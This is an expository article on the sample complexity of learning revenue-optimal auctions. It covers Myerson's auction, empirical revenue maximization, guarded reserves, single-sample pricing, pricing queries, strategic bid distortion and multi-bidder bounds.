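# Learning revenue-optimal auctions from sampled valuations: sample complexity and the use of regret to measure truthfulness

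## What does it mean to learn an auction from sampled valuations?

In auction theory, an auction is "optimal" if its rules bring in the most revenue on average when the seller doesn't know what the buyers would pay. Economists have had a full solution for selling a single item since 1981, but it requires the probability distribution of the bidders' values, which sellers don't have. Gonczarowski remarked in *Multi-Item Mechanisms* (2023) that even Google and Facebook see at best many samples from that distribution. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have been working out how close a seller can get to the highest possible revenue using only samples, and how many samples that takes.

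Sellers can use past bids to set prices that raise revenue. In 2008 Yahoo's auctions for search advertising had the same minimum price, 10 cents per click, for every keyword. Ostrovsky and Schwarz fitted a distribution of bidders' values to past bids on roughly half a million keywords and computed the best minimum price for each. For many keywords it was 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo moved its prices halfway towards the computed ones and revenue rose by several percent, as Roughgarden recounts in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (2016). Ostrovsky and Schwarz assumed that every distribution was lognormal. Researchers who study sample complexity look for guarantees that don't depend on assuming a particular shape.

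### The auction model

An auction sells one item to n bidders. Bidder i has a valuation v_i, known only to that bidder, which is the most they would pay for the item. A valuation profile lists one valuation per bidder. Each bidder submits a bid b_i, which may differ from v_i, and the auction sets an allocation and payments based on the bids b. The allocation x_i(b) is the probability that bidder i gets the item, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. The payment p_i(b) is what bidder i owes. Bidder i's utility is v_i · x_i(b) − p_i(b), the value received minus the payment. Revenue is the sum of the payments, and expected revenue is its average over the distribution of valuation profiles. The usual assumption is that this is a product distribution, meaning that the bidders' valuations are independent, though each bidder may have a different distribution F_i, where F_i(v) is the probability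 that bidder i's valuation is at most v.

To predict revenue, the seller has to predict who takes part and what they bid. Two conditions make both predictable. An auction is individually rational if a truthful bidder never expects to lose by taking part. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no bidder can gain by reporting a false valuation. Truthfulness has a strong and a weak version.

The strong version is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), which means that truth-telling is best whatever the other bidders report. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose your value is 0.8. If the best rival bid is 0.6, any bid above 0.6 wins the item at a price of 0.6, so you gain nothing by bidding below your value. If the best rival bid is 0.9, winning would mean paying 0.9, more than the item is worth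 to you. Your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay, and bidding 0.8 wins exactly when winning is profitable. The auction is also individually rational, because a truthful winner never pays more than the item is worth to them.

The weak version, Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), requires truth-telling to be best on average over the other bidders' values, provided the others are truthful. For example, suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. If the rival is truthful, a bidder with value v who reports s wins with probability s, so the expected gain is (v − s/2) · s, which is largest at s = v. This auction is therefore BIC, but it is not DSIC, because a bidder with value 0.8 who knew that the rival had reported 0.2 would do better to report 0.21 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

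This auction is equivalent to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. Two such bidders in a first-price auction would each bid half their value in equilibrium, and here the seller halves the reported values for them. The same construction works in general. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) uses it to show that a seller loses nothing by considering only auctions in which bidders report their values and honesty is an equilibrium, a result called the revelation principle.

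The halving in the example is right for uniform values but generally wrong for others, so a seller who does not know the distribution cannot be sure that an auction is BIC. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, therefore restrict the seller to DSIC auctions, which costs no revenue when there is one item.

### Myerson's solution for one item

With a single bidder, a truthful auction is a take-it-or-leave-it price r (or a random choice among such prices). It earns r if the bidder's value v is at least r, so expected revenue is r(1 − F(r)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of v. For a value uniform on [0,1] this is r(1 − r), which peaks at 1/4 when r = 1/2. The best price for a bidder with value v is v itself, so no price is best for every bidder, and the seller needs the distribution to rank prices by expected revenue.

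For several bidders Myerson's solution runs through the virtual value,

φ_i(v) = v − (1 − F_i(v)) / f_i(v),

where f_i is the density of F_i. One way to read the formula is to imagine a seller who lowers a posted price a little, so that buyers with value v now buy. Each of them brings in v. But every buyer with a higher value, a fraction 1 − F_i(v) of the total, now pays slightly less than before. The virtual value is what remains per extra buyer, and it is often negative for low v.

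Myerson proved that the expected revenue of a truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, as long as a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. A seller who has no use for the item therefore maximizes expected revenue by giving it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if every virtual value is negative. The winner pays the threshold, the lowest bid that would still have won. This auction is DSIC, yet no BIC auction earns more expected revenue.

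Two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] make a good test case. The virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. Since both bidders have the same formula, the higher value wins, and Myerson's auction becomes a second-price auction with a reserve price (a minimum) of 1/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, work out the revenue for any reserve R. Both bids fall below R with probability R², and then there is no sale. With probability 2R(1 − R) exactly one bid clears the reserve, and the seller gets R. With probability (1 − R)² both clear it, and the seller gets the lower of the two, which averages (1 + 2R)/3. Adding up gives

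expected revenue = (1 + 3R² − 4R³) / 3.

The seller's expected revenue is 1/3 without a reserve price and peaks at 5/12, a quarter more, when R = 1/2. With this reserve, the seller loses a sale one time in four, when both values are below 1/2 and the price would have averaged only 1/6. Half the time, one value is above 1/2 and the other is below, and the reserve raises the price from an average of 1/4 to 1/2.

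When bidders differ, the optimal auction can pass over the one who values the item most. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's is uniform on [0,2], so their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If they bid 0.8 and 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4. Bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7, the bid at which the two virtual values would be equal. The auction handicaps the bidder with the higher range, who would otherwise have little reason to report a high value.

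The threshold payment makes truthful bidding optimal only if raising a bid never turns a win into a loss. This condition can fail when the virtual value decreases as v rises. Myerson's ironing procedure replaces the virtual value with an adjusted version that never decreases as v rises.

Myerson pointed out that the auction stays truthful and individually rational even if the seller has the densities wrong. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is because neither the reserve prices nor the virtual-value formulas depend on what the bidder declares. So for one item, a badly estimated distribution costs the seller revenue but doesn't weaken the bidders' incentive to bid truthfully.

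### What the seller has in place of the distribution

In the learning version of the problem, the seller does not know F_1, …, F_n. The seller chooses an auction using N independent samples, each a full valuation profile from the same distribution as the coming sale. New bidders then arrive with fresh values, and only their payments count as revenue. The benchmark is still the best auction for the true distribution.

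The samples are assumed to be true valuations, but the bids recorded in a real auction can differ from the bidders' valuations. Yahoo's auction, for example, was not truthful, so Ostrovsky and Schwarz had to infer valuations from bids by assuming that the bidders were playing a particular equilibrium.

Sample complexity is the number of samples that lets the seller find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an auction within ε of the best revenue. "Within ε" has two meanings in the literature, and Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, give bounds for both:

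- Additive: the auction earns at least the optimal revenue minus ε. This suits values on a known scale such as [0,1].
- Multiplicative: the auction earns at least (1 − ε) times the optimal revenue. This suits values that have no natural ceiling.

If all values are at least 1, the optimal revenue is at least 1 as well, because the seller can always charge 1. An additive guarantee then implies the multiplicative one. (Cole and Roughgarden use a slight variant, with revenue averaged over the draw of the samples and no separate δ.)

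Either way, one value of N has to work for every distribution the seller might face, and no N is enough unless the distributions are restricted. Cole and Roughgarden give an example with one bidder, whose value is M² with probability 1/M and otherwise 0. Charging M² earns M on average. But if M is much larger than N, the samples are almost certainly all zeros, and the seller can't tell from them what M is.

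Researchers therefore study families of distributions that limit the effect of rare, huge values. The simplest is the bounded family, which contains all distributions on [0,1] or [1,H]. The number of samples needed still depends on H. If a buyer has value H with probability 2/H and value 1 otherwise, charging H earns twice as much as charging 1, but a seller with far fewer than H/2 samples will probably never see a high value.

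Regular distributions are those whose virtual value never falls as v rises. They can be unbounded. Uniform, exponential and lognormal distributions are regular, while a distribution with two well-separated peaks generally is not. The heaviest-tailed regular distribution is F(v) = 1 − 1/(v + 1), which is a borderline case because its virtual value is constant at −1.

Monotone hazard rate (MHR) distributions satisfy a stricter condition than regularity: f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. The exponential distribution, for which this ratio is constant, has the heaviest tail that the condition permits. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, one buyer in a hundred has a value above 4.6, compared with a threshold of 99 under the heaviest-tailed regular distribution.

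### Overfitting, and the standard cure

The obvious way to use the samples is to treat them as the full distribution and run the auction that maximizes revenue on them. But that auction can overfit the samples and earn little revenue from other bidders.

*Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Dughmi, Han and Nisan, 2014) gives an example where fitting an auction to a sample fails about as badly as it can. One buyer wants at most one of m items, where m is large. Independently for each item, the buyer's value is 1 with some small probability c, 2 with the much smaller probability c/m, and otherwise 0. A flat price of 1 per item earns nearly 1, since almost every buyer values at least one item at 1 or more. An auction fitted to the sample offers every item at a price of 2. For each sampled buyer with no value of 2, it also offers a lottery ticket at a price of 1,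 which gives a random item from the set that buyer valued at 1. With high probability, every sampled buyer pays the full value of their favourite item, so no auction can earn more on the sample.

A new buyer likes a different set of items. Any ticket has only about a c chance of giving this buyer an item they want, so it is worth about c to them, far below its price. The seller sells only to the rare buyers who value some item at 2, and revenue is about 2c. With c = 0.05, the seller makes roughly 0.1, whereas a flat price would have made almost 1.

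The solution is to fix a limited class of auctions in advance and pick the one with the highest average revenue on the samples. To see why this helps, start with a single auction, chosen before looking at the data, whose revenue always lies between 0 and H. Concentration inequalities bound how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that the chance that the auction's average revenue on N samples differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²/H²).

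That bound does not apply directly to the auction the seller ends up choosing. The seller chose it because it did well on these samples, and it may have done well by luck. So the seller needs all the sample averages to be accurate at once. For a class of K auctions the union bound (the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their chances) multiplies the failure probability by K. Setting the total to δ and solving for N gives

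N ≥ H² · ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many samples, every auction in the class has a sample average within ε of its expected revenue. This is uniform convergence, and *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016) uses it to derive sample bounds for several families of auctions. Suppose all the averages are accurate to within ε/2, and the seller chooses the auction with the highest one. Its expected revenue is at least its sample average minus ε/2. That sample average is at least as high as the sample average of the auction with the highest expected revenue, which is at most ε/2 below that auction's expected revenue. The seller's choice is therefore within ε of the best in the class. Accuracy of ε/2 takes four times as many samples as accuracy of ε, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the corresponding general bound, which in this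 setting is N ≥ 2H² · ln(2K/δ) / ε².

With H = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, a class of a thousand auctions needs about 8,500 samples, and a class of a million needs about 14,000. N grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so using a rich class is practical. Greater precision requires many more samples, since halving ε quadruples N.

A seller can write down at most 2^C auctions in C bits, so the logarithm of the number of auctions is at most C. Dughmi and colleagues observe that the number of samples therefore needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the description. The lottery auction is designed to violate this condition. Its menu, the list of options and prices from which the buyer chooses, has an entry for nearly every sampled buyer, so its description grows as fast as the data.

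Most interesting classes are infinite, because prices can be any real number. A rough fix is to count only the prices a computer can store. If each price takes, say, 64 bits, there are at most 2^(64d) auctions with d prices. A more careful fix is to find a finite set of auctions, called an ε-net, that contains a near-optimal auction for every distribution in the family. Guo and colleagues summarize the resulting sample complexity as roughly log(size of the ε-net)/ε². They add that this assumes about 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate the revenue of one auction, which can fail when values are unbounded.

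Uniform convergence lets a seller find nearly the best auction in a class, but the class may not contain a good one. Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, therefore split the seller's loss into representation error, the revenue given up by confining the search to the class, and learning error, the loss from choosing within it on limited data. A larger class lowers the representation error but raises the learning error. The number of samples a seller needs thus depends on how rich a class must be to contain a near-optimal auction, and on whether another argument can prove that fewer samples suffice than uniform convergence suggests. The answer differs between one buyer, several bidders and several items.

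So far we have assumed that every auction in the class is truthful. With one item, the threshold payment ensures this. With several items, Myerson's recipe no longer works, and a designer who searches a rich class of auctions may have no way to build truthfulness in. The usual substitute is to measure regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, and keep it small. This raises a second question, which is what an auction with small regret is worth to the seller and the bidders, and whether anyone can tell from samples that its regret is small.

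## How many samples does it take to price one item for one buyer?

A seller with one buyer only has to learn what take-it-or-leave-it price to post. The obvious method is empirical revenue maximization, which posts the price that would have earned the most from the sampled buyers. The seller sorts the samples from highest to lowest, v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … ≥ v_N. The top i sampled buyers would have bought at a price of v_i, so the seller posts the v_i with the largest i · v_i. The seller can skip prices between two samples, because raising such a price to the next sample up would not have lost a sale.

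Suppose the five samples are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each value by the number of samples at least that high gives 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, so the seller posts 0.6, which has the largest product. How well that price works on the next buyer depends on the number of samples and on how heavy the distribution's tail is.

### Bounded values

Posting a price p earns expected revenue p · q(p), where q(p) is the probability that the buyer's value is at least p. The seller can estimate q(p) by the fraction of samples at or above p. To rule out overfitting, these estimates have to be accurate at every price at once. For values in [0,1], Huang's *Data-Driven Auction Design I* uses a grid of prices spaced ε apart. A price between two grid points sells no more often than the grid point below it, so it earns at most ε more. A union bound over the grid then gives a sample size of order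 ln(1/(εδ))/ε².

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality makes the grid unnecessary. With N samples, the chance that the estimate of q(p) is off by more than t at any price whatsoever is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for one fixed price, so covering infinitely many prices costs nothing extra. Prices are at most 1, so the revenue estimates are off by at most t too. As before, accuracy of ε/2 puts the seller's choice within ε of the best, and solving for N gives

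N ≥ 2·ln(2/δ) / ε².

About 2,950 samples are enough for a loss of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The union bound gave about 8,500 for choosing among only a thousand auctions.

No method can improve on the 1/ε² rate. The standard proof, which Huang calls the two-point method, uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart but need different prices. For example, suppose the buyer's value is either 1 or 1/2, and the probability that it is 1 is 1/2 + 2ε in the first case and 1/2 − 2ε in the second. In the first case, a price of 1 earns 1/2 + 2ε, while prices up to 1/2 earn at most 1/2. In the second, a price of 1/2 earns 1/2, while higher prices earn at most 1/2 − 2ε. No price is within ε of the best in both cases, so the seller has to work out which case it is. This is like finding out which way a coin is biased, which takes on the order of 1/ε² flips.

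When values lie in [1,H] and the seller wants a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue, the general formula from the previous section gives a sample size proportional to H². *Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) shows that about H/ε² samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and that every method needs at least that order of samples. The best price earns at least 1 on average and is at most H, so it sells with probability at least 1/H. In the worst case, only about one in H sampled buyers would pay it, and the seller needs about 1/ε² such buyers to estimate the probability of a sale to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

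### Heavy tails

Without an upper limit on values, empirical revenue maximization can fail even for a regular distribution. For example, suppose a buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/(2v − 1) for every v ≥ 1. The virtual value is constant at 1/2, so the distribution is regular. A posted price of p earns expected revenue of p/(2p − 1), which is 1 when p = 1 and falls towards 1/2 as p rises.

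With N samples, the highest exceeds N about 39% of the time, however large N is. When it does, selling only to that buyer at full value would have brought in more than N, while selling to all N buyers at a price of 1 would have brought in exactly N. The seller will then usually post a price that is far too high and earn about half of what was possible. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the outliers grow with the sample.

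*Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample* (Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan, 2014) fixes the method by excluding the εN highest samples as possible prices, and calls the result the guarded empirical reserve. The exclusion loses little revenue because of the shape of the revenue curve R(q) = q · v(q), which gives revenue as a function of the sale probability q. Here v(q) is the price that sells with probability q. The slope of the curve at q is the virtual value of v(q). As q rises, the price falls, and for a regular distribution the virtual value falls or stays the same. The curve is therefore concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never goes above it.

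Suppose the best price sells with probability q* < ε, so the guard may rule it out. Because R is concave, R(ε) is at least as high as the straight line from the peak at q* down to zero at q = 1. So R(ε) ≥ R(q*) · (1 − ε)/(1 − q*) ≥ (1 − ε) · R(q*), and a price that sells with probability ε earns nearly as much as the best one.

Of N samples, about εN lie above a price that sells with probability ε, so the estimate of its sale probability has a relative error of around 1/√(εN). The seller needs about 1/ε³ samples to get that error down to ε. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues prove a bound of this order for every regular distribution, with an extra factor of ln(1/(εδ)).

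Cole and Roughgarden's example of a rare, enormous value shows that no rule for choosing a price, guarded or not, works for every distribution. Huang and colleagues handle irregular distributions by lowering the benchmark. If the seller only wants to match the revenue of the best price that sells with probability at least s, about 1/(s·ε²) samples suffice for any distribution, up to a logarithmic factor. This covers a distribution with two separate peaks, for instance, as long as its best price doesn't depend on very rare buyers.

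### What a single sample is worth

Dhangwatnotai and colleagues prove that, for any regular distribution, posting a single sampled value as the price earns, on average, at least half as much as the best price. The proof is short and also uses the revenue curve.

Let q be the probability that a new buyer's value is at least as high as the sample. Since the sample comes from the same distribution as the buyer's value, it is in the top tenth of values one time in ten, and likewise for any other fraction, so q is uniform on [0,1]. The expected revenue is therefore the average height of the revenue curve, which is the area under it. Because the curve is concave, that area contains the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and the peak (q*, R(q*)). The triangle has a base of 1 and a height equal to the optimal revenue, so its area is half the optimal revenue, and the expected revenue is at least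 that much.

For a value uniform on [0,1], R(q) = q(1 − q). The area under this curve is 1/6 and its peak is 1/4, so setting the price equal to one sample earns two thirds of the optimal revenue on average. The worst case is a curve that is almost a triangle. The heaviest-tailed regular distribution, F(v) = 1 − 1/(v + 1), has such a curve if we cap values at some large H.

Dhangwatnotai and colleagues connect the result to a 1996 theorem of Bulow and Klemperer, which implies that a second-price auction earns at least as much from two bidders as the best price earns from one. Each bidder in effect faces a price equal to the other's value, which is a random sample, and each contributes half of the revenue on average.

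Huang and colleagues show that no deterministic one-sample rule guarantees more than half the optimal revenue for all regular distributions. For MHR distributions, posting a price of 85% of the sample guarantees 0.589 of the optimum, and no deterministic one-sample rule can guarantee more than about 0.68. The discount helps when the buyer's value is nearly certain. Two draws from such a distribution are almost equal, so a price equal to the sample is too high about half the time, while a slightly lower price nearly always sells.

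These guarantees cover average revenue, so a price based on a single sample may still be terrible. The seller needs more samples to get close to the optimum with high probability.

### How the number of samples depends on the tail

Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, settle how many samples a seller needs to earn a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ. They cover MHR and regular distributions and a looser version of each:

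- A distribution is quasi-MHR if −ln(1 − F(p))/p never falls as p rises. This ratio is the average hazard rate between 0 and p, so the hazard rate itself may dip as long as its average doesn't.
- A distribution is quasi-regular if p · (1 − F(p))/F(p), the price multiplied by the odds of a sale, never rises as p rises.

Every MHR distribution is both regular and quasi-MHR, and all three families are quasi-regular. The number of samples needed is the table entry times a constant times ln(1/δ), which is about 3 for 95% confidence.

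| Family | Samples needed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHR | ε^(−3/2) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Quasi-MHR | ε^(−2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Regular | ε^(−3) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Quasi-regular | ε^(−3) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The powers of ε for MHR and regular distributions go back to Huang and colleagues and Dhangwatnotai and colleagues, but the earlier upper bounds had a factor of ln(1/(εδ)) where the new ones have ln(1/δ). At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is a saving of less than half. For quasi-MHR distributions, Jin and colleagues also raise the lower bound from ε^(−3/2) to ε^(−2), which shows that the looser condition really does cost more data. (The method that Guo and colleagues designed for n bidders, where the number of samples grows with n, achieves the regular rate up to logarithmic factors when n = 1.)

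To remove the extra logarithm for regular distributions, Jin and colleagues prove a version of the DKW inequality for relative errors. With about ln(1/δ)/(s·ε²) samples, the estimated sale probability is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε simultaneously at every price that sells with probability at least s. Setting s to around ε gives about 1/ε³ samples for fixed δ. Earlier proofs bounded the error separately at each price in a list and combined the results with a union bound, which added a factor logarithmic in the length of the list.

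The matching lower bound for regular distributions also uses a two-point argument. Huang and colleagues construct two regular distributions that differ only in the top 6ε fraction of buyers, but no price is near-optimal for both. Of N samples, only about 6εN help the seller tell the distributions apart, and each of those helps very little.

Finding a near-optimal price for an MHR distribution takes fewer samples than the roughly 1/ε² needed to estimate the revenue of a single fixed price to within a factor of 1 ± ε. This is possible because the seller only needs to know which of two prices earns more. Both revenue estimates come from the same samples, so if the sample contains too many high values, both estimates are too high and the errors largely cancel when the two are compared. The remaining error comes from the number of samples that fall between the two prices.

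That number is small for an MHR distribution. The best price sells with probability at least 1/e, and changing the sale probability by d from there loses at least a fraction d²/4 of the optimal revenue. A price that loses a fraction ε is therefore within 2√ε of the best price in sale probability, and on the order of √ε · N samples fall between them. That count fluctuates randomly by about its square root. The fluctuation can make the seller choose the worse price only if it reaches about εN, which becomes unlikely once N is well above ε^(−3/2). Quasi-MHR distributions keep the 1/e property, but their revenue may be flatter around the best price, so this reduction in samples is not available.

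The table shows how the sample size scales, but the actual numbers may be far larger. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit constants in the proof for regular distributions give about 3.8 million samples. The figure for quasi-MHR distributions is about 785,000. Jin and colleagues chose constants that keep the proofs simple, so the true requirement is probably much lower, but the lower bounds don't narrow it much. The argument of Huang and colleagues implies that guaranteeing 99% of the optimum takes well over a thousand samples for regular distributions, but for 95% it shows only that a handful of samples is too few.

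### Asking buyers yes or no

Sellers often can't observe a buyer's value, only whether the buyer accepted a price. A seller makes a pricing query by choosing a price and offering it to a new buyer. A query reveals much less than a sample of the buyer's value, which shows how the buyer would have responded to every price.

With queries alone, no fixed number is enough to guarantee any fraction of the optimal revenue. To prove this, Jin and colleagues consider how a method limited to T queries behaves when the buyer refuses every positive price. It tries at most T positive prices and then settles on a final one. They choose a number a so small that all of these prices are very likely to be above it, and let the true values be uniform on [0,a]. Buyers then refuse all of these prices, including the final one, so the seller earns nothing, although a price of a/2 would have earned a/4 on average.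 The uniform distribution is MHR, so even the strictest of the four conditions doesn't help, and neither does knowing that values are at most 1. Additive guarantees avoid this problem because losing a/4 hardly matters when a is tiny.

A single full sample solves it by giving the seller a rough idea of the scale. After that, the seller needs about 1/ε² queries for MHR distributions and 1/ε³ for regular and quasi-MHR ones, each times ln(1/δ). Quasi-regular distributions need a further factor of ln(1/ε). Knowing the range of values in advance also works. For that case, an earlier version of the work, *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026), gives a bound of about H/ε³ queries for arbitrary distributions, compared with H/ε² samples.

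Queries are about as good as samples for regular distributions once the seller knows the scale, but they are worse for MHR distributions because each query uses a different buyer, so the errors at two nearby prices no longer cancel. *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2021) had already found that MHR distributions lose their advantage over regular ones under queries, with both families needing about 1/ε² queries when loss is additive.

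A seller may also be able to combine samples with queries. For quasi-MHR distributions, Jin and colleagues find that ε^(−(2−c)) samples and ε^(−(2+c)) queries suffice for any c between 0 and 1, up to constants and ln(1/δ) factors. At ε = 0.1, the seller could use 10 samples and 1,000 queries, 32 samples and 316 queries, or 100 samples and no queries. The method splits the plausible price range into ε^(−c) intervals, uses the samples to pick a candidate price in each, and runs about 1/ε² queries on each candidate to find the best.

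For MHR and regular distributions, by contrast, a seller with a small constant fraction of the samples needed to learn from samples alone still needs as many queries, up to a constant factor, as a seller with one sample. A seller well short of the full sample size therefore gains little from collecting more samples before experimenting with prices.

### One distribution, more and more samples

The bounds so far must hold for the worst distribution at each sample size, and that distribution can change as N grows. A real seller faces one distribution and collects more data over time. In *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the distribution and study how fast the expected loss, the optimal revenue minus the revenue earned, shrinks as N increases.

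The change makes some impossible problems easy. In Cole and Roughgarden's example, where the high value occurs with probability 1/M, no number of samples N is enough for every M. But if M is fixed, the seller only has to see the high value once, and the chance of missing it in all N samples is (1 − 1/M)^N, which shrinks exponentially in N.

Hanneke and colleagues show that empirical revenue maximization, restricted to prices up to log N, eventually approaches the optimal revenue for every distribution, however heavy its tail. The cap rises slowly enough that rare high samples can't mislead the seller, but it eventually exceeds any fixed price.

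How fast the loss shrinks depends on the distribution:

- If the optimal revenue is finite but no finite price attains it, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.
- If some finite price is optimal, the loss can shrink at a rate as close as one likes to 1/√N. For bounded values it shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√N.
- If values also come in separate steps, such as whole cents, the loss can shrink almost exponentially. Plain empirical revenue maximization can fail even here, because nothing stops outliers from setting the price.

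The constants in these rates depend on the unknown distribution. The rates describe how a seller's revenue will improve with more data, but a seller with 500 samples can't use them to determine how close the current price is to optimal. The seller still needs the worst-case bounds for that.

### Buyers who distort the samples

All of these results assume honest samples, but buyers who know that their bids will set later prices have a reason to bid low. The samples 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 led to a price of 0.6 earlier. If the buyer with value 0.9 reports 0.4 instead, the largest product is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the price falls to 0.4. A buyer who expects to come back may be willing to lose an auction today for that lower price later.

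Deng, Lavi and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, measure how much damage this can do. Their seller first runs second-price auctions without a reserve to collect bids, then uses those bids to set a reserve price for a second round. Each auction would be truthful in isolation, but bidders have a reason to lie in the first round because their bids affect the reserve price in the second.

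A bidder who controls m of the N samples can lower the price by a proportion of at most order m · (log N)³/√N for MHR distributions. For bounded distributions, the largest possible reduction shrinks more slowly, at about N^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds require the seller to exclude at least the top m samples as possible prices. Otherwise a bidder's own high values might set the price, and hiding them could lower it sharply. A bidder's possible gain from lying therefore goes to zero as N grows, provided that the others are truthful and each bidder takes part in a limited number of auctions.

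The guarantee is meaningful only for very large datasets. With m = 1 and a hidden constant of 1, the MHR bound stays above 100% until N reaches about 25 million, and no bidder could lower a price by more than 100%. Deng and colleagues show that the incentive to shade bids fades as the market grows, but their bound doesn't justify treating a few thousand bids as honest samples.

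## How many samples does it take when several bidders compete for one item?

With several bidders, the seller must decide who gets the item as well as what to charge. If the bidders' values come from different distributions, Myerson's auction ranks the bidders by virtual value, so the seller must learn something about every bidder's distribution. Each sample is a full valuation profile, so N samples contain N values for each of the n bidders.

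Cole and Roughgarden proved that the number of samples must grow polynomially with n if the seller wants to get close to the optimal revenue. This is surprising, because in several similar problems N depends only on ε:

- If the seller has unlimited copies, as with a digital download, each bidder is a separate pricing problem.
- If all the values come from the same regular distribution, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with one reserve price, and the seller only has to learn that price.
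- If a quarter of the optimal revenue is good enough, a single sample suffices.

When bidders' value distributions differ, a second-price auction with one reserve price may earn no more than half the optimal revenue. To do better, the seller has to know how to treat an unusually high bid from each bidder. In a large auction, such bids bring in much of the revenue, but each of the n bidders may make one in only about 1/n of sales. N samples then contain only about N/n values from the top of that bidder's distribution.

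Cole and Roughgarden's proof uses heavy-tailed distributions cut off at random maximum values that the seller doesn't know. In the regular case, a bidder's virtual value is zero below the maximum and equals the bidder's full value at the maximum. When a bid is higher than anything in that bidder's samples, the seller can't tell whether it is the maximum, which should probably win, or a lower value with a virtual value of zero.

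They also proved that a polynomial number of samples is enough. Their method is a variant of the empirical Myerson auction, which treats each bidder's samples as that bidder's true distribution, irons the resulting virtual values and runs Myerson's auction. The variant leaves out the highest samples, as the guarded empirical reserve does with one buyer, and for the same reason. The proof left a large gap between the upper and lower bounds, and researchers tried to close it by limiting the class of auctions or by estimating virtual values more accurately.

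### Limiting the class of auctions

Morgenstern and Roughgarden search within a class they call t-level auctions. Each bidder has t thresholds, and a bidder's level is the number of thresholds their bid reaches. The bidder with the highest level wins, a fixed order settles ties, and nobody wins if no bidder reaches their own lowest threshold. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

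A t-level auction is a coarse version of Myerson's. In the earlier example, one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0,2]. Suppose each bidder's thresholds are the values at which their virtual value reaches 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 for bidder 1, and 1, 1.125, 1.25 and 1.375 for bidder 2. If the bids are 0.8 and 1.2, bidder 1 reaches three thresholds and bidder 2 reaches two, so bidder 1 wins, as in Myerson's auction. Bidder 1 pays 0.625 if the tie-breaking order favours them and 0.75 if it doesn't, whereas Myerson's auction would charge 0.7.

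If the thresholds mark steps of ε in virtual value, the winner's virtual value is always within ε of the highest. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, so the auction loses at most ε in expected revenue. For values in [0,1], about 1/ε levels are therefore enough to keep the representation error small.

The learning error depends on how rich the class is, which Morgenstern and Roughgarden measure by its pseudo-dimension. The class shatters a set of valuation profiles if the profiles can be given target revenues such that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some auction in the class meets every target in the first group and misses every target in the second. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. A class that can shatter large sets can fit almost any pattern in the samples, including patterns due to chance.

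For values in [0,1], the number of samples needed for uniform convergence is about the pseudo-dimension divided by ε², up to a logarithmic factor. The pseudo-dimension of t-level auctions is at most of order nt·log(nt), so setting t = 1/ε gives about n/ε³ samples. Two factors of 1/ε come from estimating revenue accurately, and the third comes from the number of levels.

Syrgkanis (2017), in *A Sample Complexity Measure with Applications to Learning Optimal Auctions*, reaches the same bound by a simpler count. Suppose the seller draws 2N samples and fits an auction to half of them. The split-sample growth rate is the largest number of different auctions that the different choices of half could produce. The gap between the fitted auction's revenue on the half it was fitted to and its revenue on the other half measures overfitting, and only auctions that some half could have produced can contribute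 to this gap. The expected loss is at most √(2·ln(growth rate)/N).

As with prices for one buyer, the seller only needs to consider thresholds at sampled values. Each of the n/ε thresholds therefore has at most 2N possible positions, and the logarithm of the growth rate is at most (n/ε)·ln(2N). Adding the loss of ε from using levels and choosing ε to balance the two losses gives a total of at most

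2 · (2n·ln(2N)/N)^(1/3).

For ten bidders and an expected loss of 0.1, this comes to about 2.5 million samples. The method's drawback is that its high-probability version multiplies the loss by 1/δ, whereas the usual bounds on N grow only with ln(1/δ).

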